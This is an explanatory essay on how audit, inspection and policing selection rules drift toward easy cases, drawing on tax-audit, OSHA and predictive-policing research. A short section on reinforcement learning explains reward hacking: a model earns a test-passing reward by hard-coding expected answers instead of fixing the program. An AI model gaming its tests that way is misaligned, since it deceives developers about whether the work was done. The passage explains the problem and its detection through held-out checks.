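# Optimizing for what is easy to find: tax audits, fraud detection and reward exploitation

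## How selection systems choose cases and count success

Tax agencies, benefit offices, banks, police departments and safety regulators all have more cases than they can examine, so each uses a selection rule to decide which ones get a closer look. The rule may be an inspector's hunch, a checklist or a statistical model that scores every case. Critics in many fields make much the same complaint, that these rules end up selecting cases where success is easy to achieve or count, while larger problems remain unsolved. Researchers who train AI systems by reward report a problem that at least looks similar, in which a system learns to collect its reward in a way nobody intended.

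The habit of looking where it is easiest to search is popularly called the "streetlight effect," after a joke about a man who searches for something far from where he dropped it because the light is better there. O'Toole traced the joke to a 1924 Boston newspaper in *Joke* (2013). In 1964, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan used it to describe a fault he saw in behavioral science, which he called "the principle of the drunkard's search." David Freedman offered "streetlight effect" as his own name for the habit in *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong* (Discover, 2010).

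### Many cases, few inspections

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) processed 271.4 million tax returns and other forms in fiscal year 2025. It closed 497,621 audits that year, according to *Compliance presence*, a chapter of its annual data book. That is one audit for every 545 filings, but the ratio is approximate because audits closed in one year usually concern returns from an earlier one.

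The inspection budget is the limit on how much an office can inspect. The office can measure it in cases, staff hours or money, and the choice matters a good deal. Budgets also change over time. Staff cuts that began in 2025 affected audits across income groups, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*, and the additional tax that auditors proposed fell from $31.9 billion in fiscal 2023 to $26.8 billion in fiscal 2025.

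Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, wrote the agency's task as an optimization problem. Let δᵢ stand for the amount by which taxpayer i's return understates the tax owed, and let aᵢ equal 1 if the agency audits that return and 0 if it does not. The agency chooses its audits to

maximize Σ aᵢδᵢ, subject to (Σ aᵢ) / N < K,

where N is the number of taxpayers and K is the share of them the agency can afford to audit. Black and colleagues set K at 0.644%, the average audit rate for 2010 to 2014. If the budget is a sum of money instead, and auditing taxpayer i costs cᵢ, the constraint becomes Σ aᵢcᵢ < K.

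Nobody knows δᵢ before the audit, so the agency has to work from a prediction. It scores every return, ranks the returns by score and audits from the top down until the budget runs out. Black and colleagues compared two kinds of score: the probability that a return understates the tax by more than $200, and the expected amount of the understatement. Either can serve as the target, which is the quantity that designers build a selection rule or training process to predict or maximize. The two scores can rank the same pair of returns in opposite orders. The researchers also used an oracle as a benchmark, a hypothetical rule that selects the returns with the largest true δᵢ.

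A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. Dollars of understated tax are a proxy too, since Black and colleagues note that the IRS must also weigh deterrence, the burden on taxpayers and the reduction of improper payments. Even a perfect prediction of δᵢ would therefore serve only part of the agency's purpose.

One measure of audit results is the hit rate, the share of inspections that find a violation, whatever its size. In tax work, its complement is the no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no change to the tax owed. Black and colleagues treat an understatement of $200 or less as no change. A low no-change rate is desirable because auditing an accurate return wastes the auditor's time and puts the taxpayer through weeks of needless worry. But finding a $201 error improves the rate as much as finding a $2 million error.

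### Operational audits and research audits

The IRS conducts two kinds of audit, and much of what researchers know about selection rules comes from comparing them. In operational audits, the ordinary kind, the agency picks returns because something about them suggests a problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes selection methods ranging from simple decision rules and manual review to ranking by a model's risk score. The IRS keeps the details confidential so that taxpayers cannot manipulate their chances of being audited. Some audit programs rank returns by total noncompliance, and examiners then read the selected returns and pick out the most promising issues. Others pursue one or a few issues from the start.

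About 70% of audits in recent years took place by mail. A mail audit asks for documents on a few items and costs the IRS much less than a meeting. If no reply arrives by the deadline, the agency generally disallows the item, so some of the changes that count as hits may result from an unanswered letter rather than a false claim. But field audits, in which an examiner meets the taxpayer in person, accounted for $19.1 billion of the $35.7 billion in additional tax that the IRS recommended or assessed through audits and automated checks in fiscal 2025.

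Research audits measure how well taxpayers comply. The IRS runs them through its National Research Program (NRP), whose examiners go through each return almost line by line. They are expensive, and Elzayn and colleagues put them at about 2% of audited returns for tax year 2014. The program has traditionally used a stratified random sample. *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the IRS sorts all returns into groups by features such as reported income, self-employment and claims to refundable credits, and picks at random within each group. Some groups can supply more than their share of the sample, and analysts correct for this with weights. If a group of one million returns supplies 1,000 audits, each of those audits stands for 1,000 returns.

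A random audit is an inspection of a case drawn by lot. If an office inspects only files that look suspicious, its records have selective labels, meaning that the true outcome is known only for the cases someone chose to inspect. A random sample shows what the whole population looks like, within the limits of what an examiner can find. The IRS uses the results of its National Research Program (NRP), which audits returns at random, to estimate unpaid tax and improper payments and to update the models that choose operational audits.

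Those models get worse as the random audit data age. In 2003 GAO reported that the IRS had last used random audits to study voluntary compliance for tax year 1988, and that a large and growing number of enforcement audits were of taxpayers who had complied. To remedy this, the IRS began the NRP with returns for tax year 2001. By GAO's figures, the sample has since shrunk from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to between 12,500 and 14,200 a year for 2007 to 2014 and about 4,000 for 2021. After tax year 2019 the IRS replaced the traditional sampling method with one that uses AI models. For 2021 it chose 2,500 returns because the models predicted a large change in tax. It drew the other 1,500, the only random audits in the strict sense, at random from groups that the models helped to define.

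### Two types of case, three measures

A small invented example shows how much depends on the choice of measure. Suppose an office handles two types of case. A type A case has a 60% chance of containing a $300 error and takes one hour to inspect. A type B case has a 20% chance of containing a $10,000 error and takes 15 hours. On average, 100 inspections of each type would go like this:

| | Type A | Type B |
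|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60 | 20 |
| Money found | $18,000 | $200,000 |
| Hours spent | 100 | 1,500 |
| Money found per hour | $180 | about $133 |

A's hit rate is three times B's, but B finds eleven times as much money per inspection. A finds about a third more money per hour. A sensible manager might put any of these three measures in an annual report.

Which of the two money measures an office should use depends on what its budget limits. An office limited to 100 inspections should use them on type B, while an office limited to 100 staff hours should use them on type A, even though both have the same target. The per-hour result is also fragile. If a type B inspection took 11 hours instead of 15, it would yield about $182 an hour, slightly more than type A. Cost figures are not always good enough to settle such a small difference. Black and colleagues, for example, estimated audit costs from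 auditors' recorded time and wages, but lacked the data to include overhead, legal fees or the time auditors spent on appeals.

Another weakness of the hit rate is that it depends on how large an error must be to count as a hit. A $300 error counts because the usual threshold in this research is $200. If the threshold were $500, type A's hit rate would fall from 60% to zero for the same tax returns.

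A higher hit rate means fewer honest people inspected per 100 inspections, but not necessarily fewer per dollar found. In 100 type A inspections, the office inspects 40 people who made no error and finds $18,000. In 100 type B inspections, it inspects 80 such people and finds $200,000. Type A is therefore easier on honest people per inspection, but type B is easier on them per dollar, with one inspected for every $2,500 found, compared with one for every $450 in type A.

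Now suppose the office has 1,000 cases of each type and 1,000 hours. The errors total about $180,000 across the type A cases and $2 million across the type B cases. Inspecting every type A case would use all the hours and leave about 92% of the money unrecovered. But the same hours would cover only about 67 type B cases and recover about $133,000, so inspecting the type A cases recovers the most the office could expect. A large problem left alone is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the selection rule is bad. This arithmetic leaves out deterrence, though. If people with type B cases notice that nobody inspects them, the $2 million may grow.

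The office also needs a source for the 60% and 20% figures. If it had inspected only type A cases, it would have no figures of its own for type B and could not draw up the table.

Agencies sometimes consider more than one measure. In October 2024, the IRS documented its plan for evaluating its new NRP sampling method. The plan lists both the number of audits that end in no change and the size of the change in the rest. GAO reports that no single factor will decide the evaluation, but the plan leaves open what happens if the two measures point to different conclusions.

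### Training on a verifier's reward

Reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial and reward, has similar parts in a different arrangement. For example, a language model might write eight attempts to repair a faulty computer program. A verifier, which may be a program, another model or a person, checks each attempt and issues a reward. In this case it runs a set of tests and gives 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. If two attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. A common kind of training algorithm subtracts that average from each attempt's reward, so the two that passed score +0.75 and the six that failed score −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make attempts like the two that passed more likely and attempts like the six that failed less likely. Over many thousands of rounds, the model's behavior shifts toward whatever earns reward.

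The verifier inspects every attempt, but each inspection covers only part of what the attempt does. Suppose one of the two passing attempts fixed the program, while the other only supplied the particular answers that the tests looked for. Both score +0.75, and training makes both more likely. Training optimizes the reward, but the reward is a proxy for a working program, because the tests only sample the program's behavior. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the designers meant it to measure. The closest equivalent to a random audit is a held-out check, a test that the learner neither sees nor trains on. Designers use it to find out whether a high score still measures what they intended.

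### Five views

Researchers and practitioners explain the focus on easy cases in five ways, only one of which defends it. The first explanation is that designers chose the wrong target, as when a model that predicts whether a tax return contains an error leads auditors toward small errors. The second is that a model trained on past inspections has little information about places nobody has inspected. The third is that organizations reward their staff and suppliers for a count, such as cases closed or frauds flagged, that no longer tracks the harm they meant to reduce. The fourth defends the focus on the grounds that easy cases are often the right ones, because a limited budget goes further on them. The fifth, from reinforcement learning, is that any sufficiently strong optimizer will find the easiest route to its score, however carefully its designers chose the score.

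## The view that the system was given the wrong target: tax audits

On this view, the model accurately ranks cases by the quantity its designers chose, but that quantity only partly tracks what they care about. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer's 2021 paper, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, describes the problem in its title. If this view is right, more data and stronger models won't help, because they only improve the prediction of A. They may also make the results worse. The remedy would be to train the same model to predict a different column of the same data.

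That makes the view fairly easy to test. A researcher can hold the cases, the method and the inspection budget fixed, change only the target, and see which cases rank highest. Two studies of US tax audits did this.

### Predicting errors or predicting dollars

Black and colleagues started from a mismatch between who understates their tax and who gets audited. In the IRS's random audits, the share of returns that understated the tax by more than $200 rose with income, and the average understatement was largest in the top tenth of incomes. But after 2010 the IRS audited people in the second to fourth tenths, with incomes of roughly $6,700 to $26,000, at a higher rate than people in any higher tenth.

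To test whether the choice of model could produce such a pattern, the researchers simulated audit selection using about 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They trained models on three-quarters of the data, tested them on the rest and used sampling weights to scale the results to the whole country. The audit budget was 0.644% of returns, or about 1.1 million audits a year.

The researchers used classification models to predict the probability of an understatement and regression models to predict its expected amount. The simplest classifier, linear discriminant analysis, adds up weighted features of a return to give a single score. It resembles the IRS's historical approach. The more flexible methods combine many decision trees, which each sort returns by a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest averages the predictions of trees built separately, while gradient boosting adds trees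 one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones.

| Method | Target | No-change rate | Understated tax found | Overlap with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Probability | 12.8% | $6.07 billion | 9% |
| Random forest | Probability | 3.5% | $3.05 billion | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | Probability | 4.2% | $4.05 billion | 0% |
| Random forest | Amount | 23.3% | $10.22 billion | 23% |
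| Gradient boosting | Amount | 20.0% | $10.20 billion | 22% |
| Oracle | True amount | 0% | $29.40 billion | 100% |

Changing the random forest's target from probability to amount more than tripled the money found, from an average of about $2,700 per audit to about $9,100. But it also raised the no-change rate from 3.5% to 23.3%, which means about 223,000 more audits a year of people whose returns were essentially accurate. The extra $7.2 billion works out at about $32,000 for each of those additional audits, a trade many people would accept.

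The difference between the two forests is strong evidence for the wrong-target view. Both forests learned from the same random audits, so neither a shortage of data nor a bias in past inspections can explain the difference. Both were also limited to the same number of audits. The ranking changes when the limit is money, because audits of high earners cost more.

The dollar figures are less certain. They rest on the assumption that an ordinary audit would find everything a research audit found, and they include some assessed tax that the IRS would never collect. They may also understate what the richest taxpayers owe. Black and colleagues capped extreme amounts at the 1st and 99th percentiles, and they cite earlier work showing that research audits miss some evasion at high incomes.

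### Why the more accurate classifier found less money

In the table, the random forest has a much better no-change rate than linear discriminant analysis but finds half as much money. An agency that switched from linear discriminant analysis to the random forest to improve its no-change rate would have lost $3 billion a year.

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Leaving aside returns that overstate the tax, the expected understatement on a return is

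probability of an understatement × average size when there is one.

A classifier ranks returns by the probability of an error and ignores the error's size, so it can miss unpaid tax. This doesn't explain why a more accurate classifier misses more of it. Black and colleagues suggest that errors on lower-income returns may be easier to predict, so a model that gets better at spotting near-certain errors selects more of those returns.

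An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an office can do 100 audits. It has 1,000 low-income returns, of which 40% contain errors averaging $2,000, and 1,000 high-income returns, of which 60% contain errors averaging $12,000. A crude classifier that uses only the income group scores every low-income return at 40% and every high-income return at 60%, so the office audits 100 high-income returns and finds 60 errors worth $720,000. A more flexible classifier picks out 100 low-income returns that have an unusual combination of entries and a 97% error rate. Nothing on the high-income returns distinguishes the ones with errors, so they still score 60%. The office therefore audits the 100 low-income returns and finds 97 errors worth $194,000.

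The new classifier is more accurate, but the office is much worse off. A model that predicted the expected amount would have scored the high-income returns at $7,200 each and the suspicious low-income ones at $1,940, so the office would have kept auditing the high-income returns.

With linear discriminant analysis, simulated audit rates rose roughly in line with income. The random forest classifier assigned almost all audits to the lower-middle and middle of the income range and none to the top fifth. Gradient boosting concentrated them between the fourth and eighth tenths, with a steep drop at the top. When the researchers switched the target to the amount, the audits moved back up the income scale, in a pattern close to the oracle's.

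If uncertainty about high incomes is part of the cause, better information should help, in addition to a better target. Black and colleagues mention reports from foreign financial institutions as one possible source. A foreign bank's report of a taxpayer's account would help a classifier distinguish honest high-income returns from dishonest ones.

An agency could keep a yes-or-no target and raise the dollar threshold for what counts as an error. When this was tried with the random forest, a threshold of $5,000 tilted the audits even further toward low incomes. At $10,000, the audits shifted almost entirely to high incomes and found about $10 billion, roughly as much as with the regression models, but the no-change rate rose to 64.1%. Some of that increase may simply reflect the stricter definition of an error. Still, the threshold seems a clumsy way to make a classifier take account of the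 size of errors, because its effect on which incomes are audited reverses between two fairly arbitrary values.

These results don't prove that classification caused the actual pattern of IRS audits. The researchers did not have the agency's models, and the simple classifier that most resembles its past practice did not disproportionately select people with low incomes. They concluded that the high audit rate among the lowest earners probably had other causes. One clue was that the spike in the 2014 audit rate at the bottom of the income scale almost disappeared when they left out most of the people who claimed one tax credit.

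### Who gets audited for a tax credit

That credit is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers with low and middle incomes. It is refundable, so if the credit exceeds the tax owed, the government pays the claimant the difference. In 2014 the maximum credit ranged from $496 for a claimant without children to $6,143 for one with three or more. Claimants can understate their tax by claiming too much credit or by reporting too little income.

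Elzayn and colleagues asked how audit rates differ between Black and non-Black taxpayers, and whether the choice between those two kinds of error helps explain the difference. They used about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, about 780,000 ordinary audits and nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

The IRS does not record race, so the researchers used each person's first name, last name and neighborhood to estimate b, the probability that the person is Black. They then used b to estimate the gap in audit rates in two ways. The probabilistic estimate divides each person between the groups, so someone with b = 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. The linear estimate fits a straight line to audit rates as b increases and takes the difference between the line's values at b = 0 and b = 1.

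Both estimates can be wrong, but in ways the researchers could work out. Let D be the true gap, let Y equal 1 if the IRS audits a return, and let B equal 1 if the taxpayer is Black. In a large sample,

probabilistic estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

linear estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

The covariance in the probabilistic formula is positive if, among people with the same b, Black people face more audits than others. The covariance in the linear formula is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher b face more audits. If both are positive, the probabilistic estimate is too low and the linear one too high, so the true gap lies between them. To check, the researchers matched 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where voters state their own race, and found that both covariances were positive.

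The probabilistic estimate is that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear estimate of the gap is 1.34 points. Together, the estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Results were similar for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018.

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits EITC claims heavily, but these facts explain only part of the gap in audit rates. Among EITC claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. This difference makes up 70% to 73% of the overall gap in the researchers' preferred breakdown, and between 32% and 83% in other breakdowns. Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause, because software selects most of these returns without using race as an input. Larger errors don't explain the difference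 among claimants either, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had understated their tax by similar amounts.

### Which errors each target finds

Elzayn and colleagues then changed the target. They treated the EITC claimants in the random audits as a small population, ranked them by each of two targets and selected the top 1.45%, the IRS's actual audit rate for claimants. The first target was total underreporting, meaning all the understated tax on a return. The second was the overclaimed amount of three refundable credits, including the EITC. For each target, they used both an oracle and a random forest that predicted dollar amounts. The audit rates below come from the probabilistic estimate.

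| Selection rule | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, non-Black claimants | Average understatement | Returns with a wrongly claimed dependent | Returns with underreported business income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Total underreporting, oracle | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 27.1% | 85.7% |
| Total underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 3.6% | 83.9% |
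| Credit overclaims, oracle | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 79.8% | 27.0% |
| Credit overclaims, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 33.1% | 31.4% |

Selecting audits by total underreporting reverses the racial gap in audit rates. Selecting them by predicted credit overclaims produces rates of 2.84% and 1.09%, close to the IRS's actual rates of 3.00% and 1.04%.

The last two columns help to explain why. Eligibility for many refundable credits depends on children, so audits that look for overclaimed credits mostly find people who claimed a child they weren't entitled to. That error can't cost the government more than the maximum credits, while the tax lost to underreported business income has no such limit. Some people earn a good living from their own business but report so little income that they appear to qualify for the EITC, and they account for the largest understatements among claimants.

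The two kinds of error are distributed differently by race. Auditors found a wrongly claimed dependent on an estimated 26.6% of returns from Black claimants and 16.3% of returns from others. The researchers did not investigate the cause, but they suggest two possible reasons: lower marriage rates among Black Americans, and rules that stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. By contrast, the largest amounts of hidden business income appear disproportionately on returns from non-Black claimants.

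An agency tracking its hit rate would have seen almost no difference between the two prediction models. Of the returns they selected, 90.2% contained some underreporting when the target was total underreporting and 89.1% when it was credit overclaims. Yet the average amount was about 70% higher with the broader target. The hit rate was more misleading in Black and colleagues' simulations, where it was higher for the less lucrative rule.

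Both prediction models in the table forecast dollars, but they differ in which dollars they count. Black and colleagues studied a different choice, whether to predict the probability of an error or its dollar amount. Elzayn and colleagues also tested yes-or-no versions of their models and found that the switch could widen or narrow the racial gap, depending on which kind of error the model predicted. Replacing probabilities with amounts therefore does not always make audit rates more even.

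The IRS keeps its selection software confidential, so the evidence that the software targeted credit overclaims is partly indirect. About three-quarters of the audited EITC returns were selected through a program called the Dependent Database, which is meant to find people who don't qualify for refundable credits, according to public government documents. The simulated credit model produced nearly the same racial gap as the real audits. The real audits also tracked predicted credit overclaims much more closely than predicted total underreporting. Together these findings make a good case, though any one of them might be a coincidence.

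### Health spending and workplace injuries

Elzayn and colleagues cite a well-known example of a similar argument from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues traced racial disparities to an algorithm trained to predict health spending instead of health itself. Spending is a convenient proxy for need because it is already recorded in dollars. But if two patients are equally ill and one gets less care, that patient's spending will be lower. An accurate model of spending will then rank that patient as less in need, and improving its accuracy will only make it reproduce the difference more closely.

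Workplace safety is a more complicated case. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting program drew up lists of workplaces with high injury rates. The data were two years old by the time they were used. The 2008 list, for example, relied on injuries from 2006 (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*). If a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its list, software randomly chose which ones to inspect.

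That lottery allowed the three researchers to compare similar workplaces with and without an inspection. Johnson and colleagues found that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries on average over five years, a drop of 9%. They then estimated what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections and a different selection rule. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results as multiples of the injuries that the program actually prevented:

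| Workplaces selected | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual program |
|---|---|
| Most injuries in past records | 1.9 times |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
| Largest predicted reduction from an inspection | 2.2 times |

The last of these targets fits OSHA's purpose best. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) points out that the workplaces with the worst records aren't necessarily the ones where an inspection does the most good. An inspector may change much more at a somewhat safer plant whose managers take advice than at a dangerous one whose managers ignore it.

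But switching from predicted injuries to the better target, predicted reductions, adds only another 0.1. Most of the improvement comes from the simplest rule, which Conversable Economist describes as looking at four years of injury rates instead of one. A workplace that has one bad accident every 20 years can top the list after that accident, even though an inspector may find little left to fix. Four bad years in a row are better evidence of a lasting problem. If that explanation is right, OSHA's main difficulty was a noisy measure of a reasonable target.

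The size of the benefit is also somewhat uncertain. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, a funder of the research, reports the analysis that the team had specified in advance. That analysis found a 4% drop in serious injuries at the workplaces actually inspected, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection, over the year of the inspection and the next three. Chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 7% of the time. The estimate is conservative because it doesn't adjust for inspections that the comparison group received later, but it is still much smaller than the published 9%. Differences between groups of workplaces are also usually harder to estimate precisely than an average effect.

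OSHA still relies on reported injuries, but no longer on a single year's reports. According to Claims Journal (2025), the agency can select workplaces that had high injury rates in 2023 or whose rates rose between 2021 and 2023 to at least twice the private-sector average. It can also select workplaces that reported suspiciously low rates or submitted no data.

### A mistake or a policy

OSHA and its critics agree that inspections should reduce injuries, so they can treat the choice of target as a largely technical matter. A harder objection applies to the tax studies. A government may have good reasons to care more about money it wrongly pays out than about tax it fails to collect. If officials decided to pursue overclaimed credits, the software did what they intended, and calling the target wrong just means disagreeing with the policy.

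This objection has some historical support. Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate for EITC claims to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration kept the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement. Estimates put the share of EITC payments that are improper at around 25%, and the federal government lists the credit as a high-priority program for reducing such payments.

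Elzayn and colleagues call the focus on credits a policy decision, but they argue that Congress did not impose it. Federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments, which in effect obliges the IRS to do a minimum number of research audits of EITC returns. But the law does not directly restrict the agency from changing the number of ordinary audits. Congress also writes the eligibility rules, which may contribute to the errors, and sets the IRS's budget, which limits how many complex cases it can take on. But Congress does not require the agency to put overclaimed credits ahead of other understated tax.

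That reply shows that the IRS had a choice, but not that it chose badly. No target in the simulations produced equal audit rates for the two groups. If the IRS had used predicted total underreporting, it would have audited non-Black claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants. Whether a target is wrong depends on the goal. Credit overclaims are the wrong target if the IRS wants to find as much understated tax as it can with a fixed number of audits, because targeting them finds less, but they may well be the right one if its first concern is the integrity of the credits. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats the IRS's choice as a plain technical error, but officials should still say which goal they have in mind.

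Policy also cannot account for the whole racial gap. An oracle for credit overclaims, which serves that policy perfectly, produces a gap of 1.08 percentage points among EITC claimants, compared with 1.75 for the prediction model and 1.96 in actual audits. Much of the excess seems to come from prediction errors that fall unevenly across racial groups. For example, valid claims by Black fathers are harder to verify because the IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and the father's details were missing for 53.6% of the children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 36.9% on others.

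Some of the racial gap may be avoidable without changing the target. Elzayn and colleagues retrained their credit model without six features that were markedly uneven by race. At the IRS's actual audit rate, the new model performed about as well as the old one, with a substantially smaller racial gap. But their model only approximates the IRS's confidential software, so removing the same features from that software might not have the same effect.

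## The view that past inspections limit what the system can learn

Black et al. and Elzayn et al. could compare targets fairly because the IRS had audited tens of thousands of returns at random. Most offices have no such random sample, so they train their models on their own past inspections, which cover only cases somebody already thought worth inspecting. On this view, a model trained on such records can have the right target and still miss large problems, because the records contain little evidence about places nobody has inspected. Each new round of inspections adds evidence about the places already inspected, so the model's estimates become more certain there without improving elsewhere.

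### What the records leave out

Let X stand for everything an office has on record about a case. Let D equal 1 if the office inspects the case and 0 if it does not, and let Y be the outcome an inspection would reveal, such as the amount of understated tax. The office wants to know E[Y | X], the average outcome among all cases with the same record. But it sees Y only when D = 1, so its data yield E[Y | X, D = 1], the average among the cases it inspected. The two averages are related by

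E[Y | X] = P(D = 1 | X) · E[Y | X, D = 1] + P(D = 0 | X) · E[Y | X, D = 0].

The office can estimate everything on the right-hand side except the final average, which concerns the cases it skipped.

If inspected and skipped cases with the same X have the same average outcome, then E[Y | X, D = 1] equals E[Y | X], and the office can use its inspection records to estimate the average outcome for all cases with that X. This holds when nothing outside X influenced both the choice to inspect and the outcome, as when the office picks among similar cases by lottery. The office must also have inspected at least a few cases of every kind.

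Suppose 100 restaurants have identical records. An inspector visits the 20 that smell bad, finds violations in 10 of them, and doesn't record the smell. Of the other 80 restaurants, 8 have violations. A model trained on the inspections would predict a 50% risk for any restaurant with that record, but the true rate is 18%.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, named this problem. Its main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that person. The paper also proposes a partial solution, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges see similar defendants, and one releases 90 of every 100 while the other releases 80. Because the outcomes for all 90 are known, researchers can let a model pick the 10 riskiest, treat those 10 as detained, and compare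 the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the stricter judge's 80. But the method can't be used to assess the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. Similarly, an office can use its records to learn which inspections it could have skipped, but not which ones it should have added.

Weighting the records, as analysts do with the IRS's research audits, may not solve the problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections for biased samples often fail in this setting, even if the records include everything that influenced which cases were inspected, because no weight can make up for a kind of case that nobody inspected. The paper proposes filling in the missing outcomes where experts consistently agree, on the assumption that they agree because they are right. For an inspection office, that could mean recording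 cases as clean because every inspector skips them, when the dispute is about whether such cases are clean.

### One-sided feedback

Computer scientists had studied a simpler version of the problem since at least 2000, when Helmbold and colleagues analyzed what they called apple tasting. A learner must taste or discard each apple in a series. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) worked out how much this one-sided feedback increases the number of mistakes.

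An example from Raman and colleagues can be restated in terms of inspections. Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases of many kinds, and only one kind is fraudulent, though the office doesn't know which. If it learned the truth about every case whether or not it inspected, it would make only one mistake, missing the first fraud and catching all the rest. With one-sided feedback, it learns the truth only about the cases it inspects, so it has to inspect some blindly. If it inspects each case with probability p, it wastes up to 10,000p inspections on honest cases and misses about 1/p frauds before it catches one. The total is lowest when p is 1%, with about 100 wasted inspections and 100 missed frauds. For T cases the total is about 2√T, and Raman and colleagues show that no method can avoid growth in proportion to √T.

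If every kind of case except one is fraudulent, the office can inspect everything until it meets an honest case and then leave that kind alone, so it makes only one mistake. With one-sided feedback, the office learns that an inspection was needless as soon as it makes it, but it may make many mistakes before it discovers a neglected problem.

An office usually has more freedom than the apple taster, because it can choose which case to examine next. This sometimes helps a great deal. If every claim above some unknown amount is fraudulent, for example, the office can start with the largest claim and work down until it finds an honest one. But *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) implies that this freedom is of limited use when only one kind of case is fraudulent, because the number of mistakes still grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

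Giving up on a group of cases can be rational. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studied decision makers such as lenders, who must make a loan to learn whether the borrower will repay. A lender who values future gains less than present ones does best to stop lending to a group after sufficiently bad early results, and so never learns whether those results were bad luck. But if the lender cares only about the average gain over an unlimited future, the best policy always leaves some chance of another loan.

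### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modeled what happens when police feed the results of their patrols back into the system that directs them. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day has three steps:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, notes its color and puts it back.
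2. The officer visits the district of that color and finds an incident with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds an incident, another ball of that color goes into the urn.

The goal is for each district to receive patrols in proportion to its crime.

Suppose the true rates are equal and the urn starts with one ball of each color. If the first find is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of visiting A rises from 50% to 67%. A second find in A raises it to 75%, a third to 80% and a fourth to 83%. The first four finds all come from the same district 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% if the officer chose districts by tossing a coin. A's share of the patrols eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%.

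The longer the history, the less chance matters and the closer A's final share is likely to be to its starting share. If the urn starts with n_A red balls and n_B black ones, A's final share follows a beta distribution with parameters n_A and n_B, whose average is the starting share. So if police once patrolled A more heavily and the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, A will probably keep about 60% of the patrols indefinitely, even though the districts are identical.

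If the rates differ even slightly, the model never settles at the right answer. Say A's rate is 10% and B's is 11%, so that B should get 52.4% of the patrols. If B currently gets a share p, its expected share of new finds is

0.11p / (0.11p + 0.10(1 − p)),

which is always larger than p unless p is 0 or 1.

| B's share of patrols | B's share of new finds |
|---|---|
| 50.0% | 52.4% |
| 52.4% | 54.8% |
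| 75.0% | 76.7% |
| 90.0% | 90.8% |

Each find therefore tends to push B's share up, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100%, though this can take a very long time. At average growth rates, if two such districts started with 50 balls each, it would take about 110 million days for B to receive three-quarters of the patrols. For districts this similar, the practical danger is that old imbalances persist.

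The process speeds up if the system discards old data. Forecasting software often trains on a recent window of data, so the researchers also ran a version in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved toward sending all of them there.

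Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. An officer who only wants to find as many incidents as possible should spend every day in B, as long as extra patrols there keep finding incidents at the same rate. When the rates are equal, every allocation of patrols finds the same number. The harm in these cases is the unequal burden on residents and the false picture of where crime happens.

A rule that always chooses the higher estimate can fail even at maximizing finds. Suppose B's true rate is 20% and A's is 10%, but the first five visits to B find nothing, which happens about a third of the time. Once the officer has found anything in A, no one following the rule will go back to B. Wei cites a more general result by Kilbertus and colleagues that such fixed cutoffs can keep later policies from performing well, while a policy that keeps some randomness allows the office to learn the best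 one.

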